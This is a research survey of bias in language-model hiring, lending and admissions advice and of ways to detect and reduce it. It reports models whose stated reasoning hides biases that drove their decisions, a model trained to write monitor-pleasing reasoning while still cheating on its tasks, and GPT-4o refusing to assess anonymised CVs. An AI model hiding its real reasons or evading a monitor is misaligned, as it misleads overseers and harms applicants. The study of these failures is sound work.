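Every model had at least one unverbalized bias. In one loan test, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either response. When it rejected the application, it treated the applicant's debts relative to income as an insurmountable concern. When it approved the application, it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed those debts. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion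 in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between versions.

The reasoning in the other 87.6% did not necessarily omit the real reason. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some decisions would have flipped even between identical files, and religion would not have caused those flips. But chance can't easily explain a one-sided difference of 3.7 points. In this study, between 5% and 20% of pairs typically flipped. Even if 20% flipped here, religion would account for at least 3.7 of those 20 points, or 18.5% of the flips, more than the share in which the model cited it. If only 10% flipped, religion would account for at least 37% of the flips.

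Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unverbalized biases across the seven models, with effects from 1.5 to 6 points and an average of 3.4. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Both Gemma models also approved fewer loans when the applicant wrote casually. For 17 of the 52 biases, the confidence interval included zero, but the intervals appear to have been calculated without accounting for the pairing of the files, which would make them too wide.

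The models cited most of the factors that influenced them, including the strongest ones. In the hiring test, living in the employer's city instead of a distant country raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in its reasoning every time the decision flipped. Good English raised the rate by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. The models left out some factors with small effects, many of which an employer isn't allowed to consider.

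Under the researchers' chosen threshold of 30%, a factor can count as unverbalized even if a model cites it in more than a quarter of the relevant responses. A somewhat different threshold would have changed little, because the models tended to cite a factor either very often or hardly at all. Only about 8% of the factors had citation rates between 20% and 40%. The researchers also tested the method by telling a model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The method caught 34 of 40 such planted biases, but it can't find a factor that nobody proposes.

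A model that states more of its reasons isn't necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the admissions test, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a plus because it "adds diversity value". The study found no unverbalized bias in Grok's admissions decisions, but its preferences may have been as strong as those of the other models. Because Grok stated its preferences, a college could decide whether it agreed with them.

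### Whether reasoning models are more faithful

To test faithfulness, researchers often add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions using it. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. In a separate study by Yanda Chen and others, the rates were about 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports Chen's result as under 20%, perhaps because the rate depends on the kind of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while using it in their answers.

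These tests are narrow. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that one comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones used a single kind of hint on a single set of exam questions. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, the reasoning model's advantage disappeared. On loan applications, the ordinary model cited 104 of the 107 factors that clearly affected its decisions and the reasoning model cited 96 of 99, leaving each with three unverbalized biases. This is only one pair of models, but a plausible explanation is that a planted hint is a sentence the model can cite, while a preference for formal writing isn't stated anywhere in the file.

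Some researchers think that hint tests make models look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to look harder at option C and find a good argument that really does support that answer. Similarly, a name could lead a model to read a CV more generously. Every reason the model gave might really support its decision, but it would still have read the CV of the applicant with the other name less generously.

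How much the written steps matter also depends on the task. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need them to solve a hard problem, in which case the text is part of how the model reaches its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Models can judge a CV without writing any steps, as they did when Gao and colleagues allowed only a one-word answer. The reasoning in a hiring recommendation may therefore contribute less to the answer than the reasoning in a difficult proof, though the evidence for this is indirect.

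Training can widen the gap between a model's stated reasons and its real ones. In one experiment, Bowen Baker and others rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat on its tasks. Similarly, a hiring model trained never to mention race might still be influenced by it.

The most practical check is to change the file and see how the model responds before considering its explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it. They also tried three tools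 that read a model's internal activity, but none improved predictions of such changes over using the conversation alone. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost $1 to $2.

*Position* (2026) proposes testing reasoning in a similar way, by changing whatever the model called decisive. If a model turns down nurse B and says the decisive reason is that she has never managed a budget, the hospital can add that experience to a copy of her file and ask again several times. If the answer is still no, her lack of budget experience wasn't decisive. It may still have counted against her, because a nurse with two serious gaps can be turned down even after one is filled. If the answer changes to yes, the lack of experience mattered, but her name may have mattered too, and the hospital would need to test that separately.

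### What quoted evidence adds

An employer can have the model fill in a rubric and quote the line of the CV that supports each mark. Software can then check that every quotation appears in the CV, which catches invented facts. If the model marks a requirement as met but quotes nothing, the recruiter knows to look again. The applicant also gets something specific to dispute.

But the same accurately quoted fact can support opposite verdicts. In another of the loan tests, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, calling the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. The model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the responses where ethnicity flipped the decision.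 Gemini 2.5 Flash called a score of 1130 on the SAT, an American admissions test, a "significant hurdle" for Christopher Taylor. For Christina Taylor, whose application was otherwise the same, it suggested that the score might not fully reflect her potential.

People do something similar. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between men and women for jobs associated with one gender. Participants changed their idea of what the job required to match the credentials of whichever applicant had the gender they wanted, though they didn't misjudge the applicants' strengths. When they committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

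This suggests that a rubric should settle in advance both which evidence to look for and how to interpret it. A college could decide how to rate an SAT score of 1130 before it opens any files. If the rubric asks only for "academic potential" with a supporting quotation, the model can reinterpret the score as freely as it could without a rubric. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether requiring quotations reduces hidden influences. Roy and colleagues found that some models often failed to notice that a required qualification was missing, even when the rubric named it, so an employer can't assume the marks are correct either.

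### The case for models that people can read

Some critics think that explaining an opaque model is the wrong goal. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of such a model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation that is right 90% of the time misleads one person in ten, and that person can't tell. Rudin would instead use an interpretable model, such as a points system or a short list of rules, which people can follow from start to finish.

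The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Complicated forms also invite mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

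$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

The short list isn't obviously fair, since it treats young men differently from young women. But anyone can see that it does and object.

Rudin's argument is strongest for tidy data such as ages and numbers of offences. A CV is free text, so someone has to extract facts from it before any rule can apply. A hospital could use a language model to do this, then apply a published points formula to the facts. The formula's scores might be close to those the model would give, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that a simple sum explained 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores for freelance developers. The extraction would still be opaque, but a recruiter can check an extracted fact against the CV in a few seconds.

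Rudin also suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable one performs equally well. This rule is hard to apply to ward managers, because there is no agreed outcome for judging which model performs better. The lack of one arguably favours the points formula, because the language model has no proven advantage to make up for its opacity.

The usual reply is that human decisions are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Recruiters often act on a hunch and find reasons for it afterwards. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) notes that hiring committees give only coarse reasons, such as unconvincing references, and never describe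 what went on in their members' brains. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, according to Young's (2022) report on their research for the British Psychological Society.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that they are opaque in a stable and familiar way, while models change quickly and differ from one another, so they may discriminate in new and unexpected ways. The hiring audits partly support this. Experiments on American employers about two decades apart both found a disadvantage for applicants with Black names, whereas the gap in language models changed direction between GPT-3.5 and many of its successors. But Kline and colleagues found that some firms favoured men and others women, so people are less uniform than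 Hill suggests. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in some situations.

Barez and colleagues give a more practical argument for expecting more of models, which is that their stated reasons are much easier to test than a manager's. An employer can question a manager and compare the answers with documents, but can't examine the manager's thinking directly or have the manager judge the same nurse 200 times under different names. An auditor can examine a model's internal workings and run the same case repeatedly with only the name changed. A model's stated reasons may well be at least as reliable as a manager's, but an employer has less excuse for accepting them unchecked.

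## Changing the input, the prompt or the model to improve the advice

If an employer finds that applicants' names affect its model's verdicts, it can change what the model reads, tell the model what to ignore, collect the verdicts differently or alter the model itself. The employer can also send doubtful cases to a person.

### Removing names and other clues

The obvious first step is to delete the candidate's name. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this on 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format. They gave each CV twelve men's and twelve women's first names in turn, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored every version from 1 to 10. CVs with a woman's name scored 0.16 points higher on average than the same CVs with a man's name. When software replaced the name with a placeholder, nearly all of that advantage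 disappeared.

Replacing the name with a placeholder had to remove the gap between men and women, because the versions differed only in the name. The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but the CVs of real men and women also differ in other ways. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the anonymised files, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer whose software counted a missing answer as a rejection would turn those applicants away.

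In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the clues that remain after the name is removed from a CV. They started with 100 nameless CVs written to suit real job advertisements in Singapore. To each they added a few lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups. This gave 4,000 versions, and all the versions for a given job had the same qualifications.

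Gemini 3 Flash could identify the intended ethnic group almost every time from the languages on a CV alone, but it needed more information to identify gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.47 for gender with only languages, 0.77 when the CV also listed activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Human volunteers who saw all the added lines did about as well.

The 18 models in the study also generally ranked CVs suggesting Chinese men highest and usually placed those suggesting Malay or Indian women near the bottom. In a smaller test where the CVs differed only in the languages listed, all four models chose the Chinese-associated version most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

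Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes, so ordinary CVs probably give weaker signals. Membership of a robotics club may also be evidence of an applicant's skills. An employer could delete the sections on activities and languages, but a clinic in Singapore might have good reason to want a nurse who speaks Tamil.

The wording of a CV can signal gender even without a name. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries from 2,484 CVs. The men's versions had men's names and words such as "decisive", while the women's had women's names and words such as "empathetic". The models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the men. The researchers then paired each set of words with both men's and women's names in 300 of the CVs. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third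 and three fifths of the gap, so deleting them would leave the rest. An employer would have to rewrite the CVs to remove the remaining gap, and Chen and Xiao found that rewording a CV can itself change the verdict.

Photographs are easier to leave out. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) compared CVs with and without a computer-generated portrait. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the portrait noticeably increased the direct effect of race or gender on the score.

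The job advertisement is part of the input too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. Rewriting an advertisement can change the bias, but the effect of the same wording varies between models.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

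In a separate test, Hoffstedde and colleagues left the names in and told the models to disregard both name and gender completely. The women's average advantage fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. By their estimates, the instruction is unlikely to have removed more than about two fifths of the advantage. They tried only one wording, and another might work better.

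Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias prompts, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. Even with these prompts, bias returned when they added realistic details to the tests. For example, adding information from Meta's careers page raised Mistral Small's racial gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates.

Karvonen and Marks deleted the page's language about diversity to check whether it caused the bias, but GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured Black and female candidates by similar amounts. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10%. The models never mentioned race or gender in their reasoning, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed that the instruction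 had failed.

*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* points out that an instruction to be fair relies on the model's own implicit idea of bias. For example, a model might give a woman more credit than a man for the same career without treating this as discrimination.

Instructions can also make the advice worse. In the mortgage tests by Agarwal and colleagues, telling Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner widened its gap in denials between minority and White areas from 12.0 to 14.1 points. A reminder of the law widened Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The reminder also made the stated reasons less useful. The models gave "Other" as a reason clearly more often for minority areas in 20 of 60 comparisons without the reminder and in 35 with it. The unfamiliar chat format in these tests may have weakened the instructions.

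Indirect approaches haven't worked reliably either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation reduced the gaps between groups in some models and widened them in others. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results from asking for reasons and from adding a statement in favour of diversity. When Keita and colleagues told models to act as a senior expert with fairness training, the salary gap remained.

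Adding an instruction takes little effort, so it is worth trying, but the employer has to test it with the full prompt it will use, including the company description and the cut-off.

### Changing the procedure

An employer using a model to compare two applicants can ask twice, swapping their order the second time, and treat the applicants as tied if the model's choice changes. This doubles the number of requests but is necessary even with good models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a test of how well models judge written answers, MiniMax-M2.7 was among the stronger judges but changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

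Rating applicants one at a time avoids order effects, and in Rozado's study it also shrank the preference for women, but Tan and colleagues found similar gaps between groups with both methods. In their single ratings, all 41 versions of a CV should have tied for the top score because they had the same qualifications, but on average a group had a version with the top score in only about 30% of jobs. An employer that shortlists only the highest scorers would therefore reject people over a hobby or a language. Treating scores within a few points of each other as equal would reduce this problem.

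Scoring candidates on separate criteria does not guarantee fairness. The models in the Japanese study scored professional experience, relevance to the role and cultural fit separately, but women's names still raised the scores for cultural fit by 0.14 points. These criteria were broad, and a rubric that specifies what earns each mark may reduce the effect of names.

Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not constant bias. Suppose each score is the sum of the score the applicant should get, a constant bias *b* and a random error. Over many runs the random errors mostly cancel out, but *b* is the same every time, so it remains in the average. If a model adds 0.16 points for women on average, the average of a hundred runs will still include those 0.16 points. Because there is less random variation, the bias will also determine the outcome of close cases more consistently.

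Combining different models helps more, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If *n* judges are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models, so the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, a hundred models would be worth only about 4.6. Repeated judgments from one model are worth much less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of at least 0.94 between the errors of judges that were all the same Qwen3 model, so any number of them would be worth little more than one.

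A panel of models can reduce bias if its members lean in different directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that larger panels were less biased when judging the sentiment and toxicity of texts, and that adding a second model reduced bias the most. But all five models in the Japanese study favoured women, though one only slightly, so a panel of the five would still have given women an advantage of about 0.16 points. *CARE* (2026) lists length and formality as other features that can sway all the judges at once.

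### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list at each layer. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Activations for texts about Black applicants tend to lie in slightly different places from those for texts about White applicants, and Karvonen and Marks used that difference to remove the influence of race.

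They ran the model on invented decisions about people and averaged its activations separately for Black and White people. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that tracks race. They scaled it so that numbers that always vary a lot wouldn't dominate, and set its length to 1. Call the result *u*, and let *m* be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edit replaces every activation *v* with

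$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

Here *v · u* is the activation's position along the race direction. If the Black average is at 4 and the White average is at 2, the midpoint is 3. Activations at 4.5 and 1.8 would both move to 3, and their components at right angles to the race direction would not change. Karvonen and Marks did this at every layer and for every token, and did the same for gender. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

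The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all, including tests with company details and strict cut-offs. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Unlike a filter, the edit doesn't require anyone to list every clue in advance.

The table shows two possible costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

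| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

With 400 applicants, Gemma 3 12B would accept 54 more people after the edit, an increase of 13.5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, which probably explains only part of this increase. If Black applicants had a 12-point lead, raising White applicants to the same level would add 6 points to the overall rate. Closing an equally large gender gap by raising the lower rate would add another 6, for a total of 12. The edit may also have made this model more lenient in general.

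The tests also didn't measure whether the edited models still picked the better candidates. Castleman and colleagues make the same complaint about most research on screening, which compares outcomes between groups and overlooks validity.

An employer can make such an edit only if it can access the model's internal numbers, which companies don't provide for models such as Claude or GPT. The edit also covers only the traits someone has chosen. Wang and colleagues found that post-training shifted models' internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds, but shifted their representations of race and gender towards higher odds. An edit for race and gender therefore wouldn't target the disability penalty.

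An edit doesn't necessarily erase the information, either. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three simple edits that switched the gender in Llama 2 7B's activations. A new classifier trained on the edited activations could still recover the original gender at least 89% of the time. A more complex edit cut this to 63%, but accuracy in predicting the person's profession also fell, from 56% to 49.5%. Results may differ for edits that set gender to a midpoint instead of switching it.

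Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that models could treat mortgage applicants with Black and White names alike while still carrying a racial signal that could change their decisions. Models may also associate race with other qualities. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that moving activations along a direction associated with expertise changed hiring rates. It also reports that groups differed in their positions along such a direction, even where the hiring decisions didn't clearly show a difference. An edit that targets race might leave some of that difference in place.

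### Letting the model decline to decide

A model that may decline to decide a case has two measures of performance, its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. Suppose it would misjudge 40 of 400 applicants, or 10%. If it passes 100 applicants to a recruiter and 25 of the 40 mistakes are among them, it makes 15 mistakes in the remaining 300, or 5%. If it picks the 100 at random, about 10 of the mistakes will be among them, so its error rate will still be about 10%, and the recruiter will have just as many extra applicants to review.

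Models aren't very good at declining to answer when they should. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to give a wrong answer when they had too little information, and their stated confidence was unreliable. An employer can instead set a threshold, for example by having a person review every applicant for whom the model gives "yes" a probability between 30% and 70%. The alternative is to train the model to decline, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers, not better choices about when to decline.

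A more cautious model can leave more work for people. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to identify the correct legal ruling or abstain if there wasn't one. A model called Jev gave a wrong ruling 7.7 percentage points less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it also abstained on 26.2% of the questions that did have a correct answer, compared with less than 8% for Gemini.

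A system can sometimes meet a fairness rule if it is allowed to abstain. The rule of equalised odds requires the pass rate for qualified people to be the same in every group, and the pass rate for unqualified people to be the same in every group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a system forced to decide every case can't always satisfy equalised odds. The paper proposes abstaining when the evidence rules out giving the same answer to everyone in a group of similar people. For example, if half of a large group of similar borrowers repaid and half didn't, neither approving nor denying all of them would fit the evidence.

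A hospital choosing between nurses has no error rate to rely on, but it can still flag cases where the model's advice is unstable, either with a reliance certificate or by asking the model again with the nurses' order and names swapped. It should also check whether one group is flagged more often, because that group will wait longer for a decision.

### Choosing what to correct

Yu and colleagues built about 61,000 CVs in which education, experience, names and addresses varied with race and gender roughly as they do in the American population. They divided the gap between groups' scores into three parts:

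$$\text{total gap} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect through qualifications} + \text{effect through names and addresses}$$

Suppose men score 2 points higher because they have more years of experience, but the model adds 2 points when the applicant has a woman's name. The average scores are equal, so an auditor who compares only outcomes will miss the preference for women, which swapping the names would reveal. If the employer removes that preference, men will score 2 points higher on average. Yu and colleagues found opposing effects that largely cancelled out in 6 of their 120 tests. In another 6, the gap came only from qualifications.

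Anonymisation and edits to the model's internals mainly aim to treat identical files equally. They can't be expected to close a gap between men and women that comes from qualifications, such as one created by a rule requiring five unbroken years of employment. The employer could set a different cut-off for women, but identical files would then get different results. It could instead accept five years in total, which would treat everyone alike and probably narrow the gap. What counts as a legitimate qualification is also a choice, since years of experience partly reflect who stayed at home with children.

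Some researchers think that equal treatment is often the wrong goal. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness sometimes requires recognising real differences between groups, and reports that prompts can make models do this more or less. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may fail at this because they treat everyone identically, which is easier than working out when a difference matters. For example, a nurse who spent two years in cancer treatment might do better if her file mentioned the illness and the model discounted the gap in her employment. A filter that removed the illness from her file would leave the gap unexplained.

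## What human review catches and what it misses

Human review lets a person examine, change or reject a model's advice before it takes effect. Employers and lawmakers want it partly because a person can ask about missing information. If software deletes a nurse's illness from her file, for example, a recruiter can ask her about the gap this leaves, but the software can't. *Better together*, an article about fairness under the European Union's AI Act, identifies three expected benefits in earlier research. Reviewers should reduce bias and error, take account of individual circumstances, and give the applicant someone who is accountable, since the law can't hold a model liable. Most employers say they have some form of review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it.

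### When a reviewer improves the advice

A reviewer can correct bad advice, but she can also overturn good advice. Let *e* be the share of the model's verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct verdicts that she overturns by mistake. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$c\,e > o\,(1-e)$$

Suppose a model misjudges 40 of 400 applicants, and a reviewer corrects half of those mistakes. If she also overturns 5% of the 360 correct verdicts, she adds 18 mistakes, so her review reduces the total by only two, to 38. If she overturns 10%, she adds 36, and the total rises to 56, which is worse than using the model without review.

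The more accurate the model is, the harder it is for a reviewer to reduce the number of errors. If 10% of the model's verdicts are wrong, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. If 2% are wrong, she has to be more than 49 times as likely.

This calculation counts all mistakes equally and assumes each case has a right answer. Nobody can count the mistakes in a choice between two ward managers, so experiments on review mostly measure how often people follow the advice and whether their decisions favour one group.

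### People who followed biased advice

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct racial bias in advice about whom to interview. They recruited Americans online and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios from 528 of them. In each scenario, the participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. A separate panel had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. All the candidates had men's names, and their CVs also signalled race by listing student and cultural associations.

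The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, instead of having a model judge these CVs, so that they could control the bias. They based the moderate level of bias on the preferences of the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested earlier. At the severe level, the advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Each participant first chose without advice, then with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order.

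Anyone who chose three qualified people had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated percentage of shortlists with a White majority. The well-paid jobs included nurse practitioner, and the low-paid jobs included housekeeper.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 41 |
| Balanced | 49 | 54 |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75 | 70 |
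| Severely favours White candidates | 90 | 85 |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25 | 23 |
| Severely favours the other group | 9 | 14 |

Without biased advice, participants showed no clear racial preference. With moderately biased advice, the study couldn't distinguish their choices from the recommendations. With severely biased advice, they resisted slightly, and their choices fell short of the 100% or 0% that full agreement would have produced.

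A shortlist with a White majority still included one candidate from the other group, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of the people chosen were White. If 90% of shortlists have a White majority, White candidates get an interview 95% of the time and the others 55%, compared with about 75% for both groups without advice. The impact ratio is then 0.58.

Recognizing that the advice was poor only partly protected participants from its influence. Among those who called it poor, advice severely biased against White candidates still made them about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority for well-paid jobs. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming.

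Participants had little reason to resist the advice, because the candidates were equally good and following it always led to a reasonable shortlist. A single shortlist of two White men and one Black man is also unremarkable, so a careful reviewer who sees one case at a time may never notice a bias that would be obvious across a hundred cases.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it made less stereotyped choices. For example, they chose Black candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the evidence because the overall pattern was statistically clear but none of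 the individual comparisons was. The study also found no clear sign that the test made people follow biased advice less.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, and some may have paid little attention. Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios, or 15%, because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, whom the advice never recommended. The time limit was less artificial, because the researchers matched it to the minute or so a real recruiter may spend on a CV. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, told HRD that real hiring data are almost impossible to get.

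### Professionals who gave the advice little weight

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with professionals in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had added more numbers or repaid more. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

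About a third of the professionals received no advice. The rest received advice from one of two statistical systems, neither of them a language model. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the discriminatory one used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants followed the two systems equally often, even though the researchers warned them that relying on the discriminatory one might lead them to discriminate.

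The full report shows that the professionals gave little weight to either the fair or the unfair AI system. Even when a system recommended one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Joint Research Centre has described this result in two ways that can seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not it was fair, which could be misread as meaning that they followed both.

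The human-resources staff would probably have made better choices if they had relied more on the systems. With or without advice, they chose applicants who averaged 59 or 60 correct sums, no better than a random choice. Always following the fair system would have raised the average to 61, and always following the discriminatory one would have raised it to 65. These figures may overstate how well the systems perform, because the researchers had trained them on the same group of applicants.

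The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without it, they slightly favoured women and Germans. The fair system largely removed the preference for women, while the discriminatory one shifted choices towards men and further towards Germans. A reviewer who rejects nearly half of a system's strongest recommendations can still pass on its bias, because a small but consistent influence changes the average over thousands of choices.

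Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with advice as without it. Before the experiment, German and Italian participants had said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. An applicant could therefore suffer from both the system's bias and the reviewer's.

It isn't clear why these European professionals relied on advice so much less than the participants in the American experiment. The Americans were choosing between equally good CVs, where a recommendation can easily decide the choice. The Europeans saw the system's preferences in detail, had money at stake and were predicting something unlike ordinary job performance. Because they are professionals, the Europeans are better evidence of how real reviewers behave, but the American task was closer to what a recruiter does with a chatbot.

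### Automation bias and the effect of explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

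The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it would help. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that the professionals in the study showed aversion rather than automation bias. It also cites research in which people relied on advice selectively, accepting it when it confirmed what they already believed. For example, a recruiter who doubts older applicants might check the model's work only when it recommends one.

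Better advice can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI system. With a better system, they seemed to fall "asleep at the wheel".

In the research that Wilson and colleagues review, some explanations reduced excessive reliance on a model and others didn't, and they were more useful when the task was difficult. An explanation can help a reviewer catch a mistake if checking it takes less effort than judging the whole case again. For example, if a model rejects a nurse because her licence has expired, the recruiter can look up the date, but if the reason is that she "lacks leadership presence", the recruiter has nothing to look up and the phrase may only make the verdict more persuasive.

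Suppose a reviewer accepts 70% of the model's verdicts, whether right or wrong, and persuasive explanations raise this to 90%. The share of wrong verdicts that she corrects falls from 30% to 10%. If most of the verdicts are right, the final decisions will improve, but only because she overrides the model less often, and the employer would get even better decisions by dropping the review. If the model is right only half the time, as it might be on close cases, accepting more of its verdicts doesn't improve the decisions.

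Plus and minus signs beside each of an applicant's traits gave the European professionals a kind of explanation too. Their choices were still no better than chance, and the discriminatory system's marks for nationality pushed them towards German applicants. Those marks at least reflected how the system worked, which a language model's written reasons may not do.

### Decisions that never reach the reviewer

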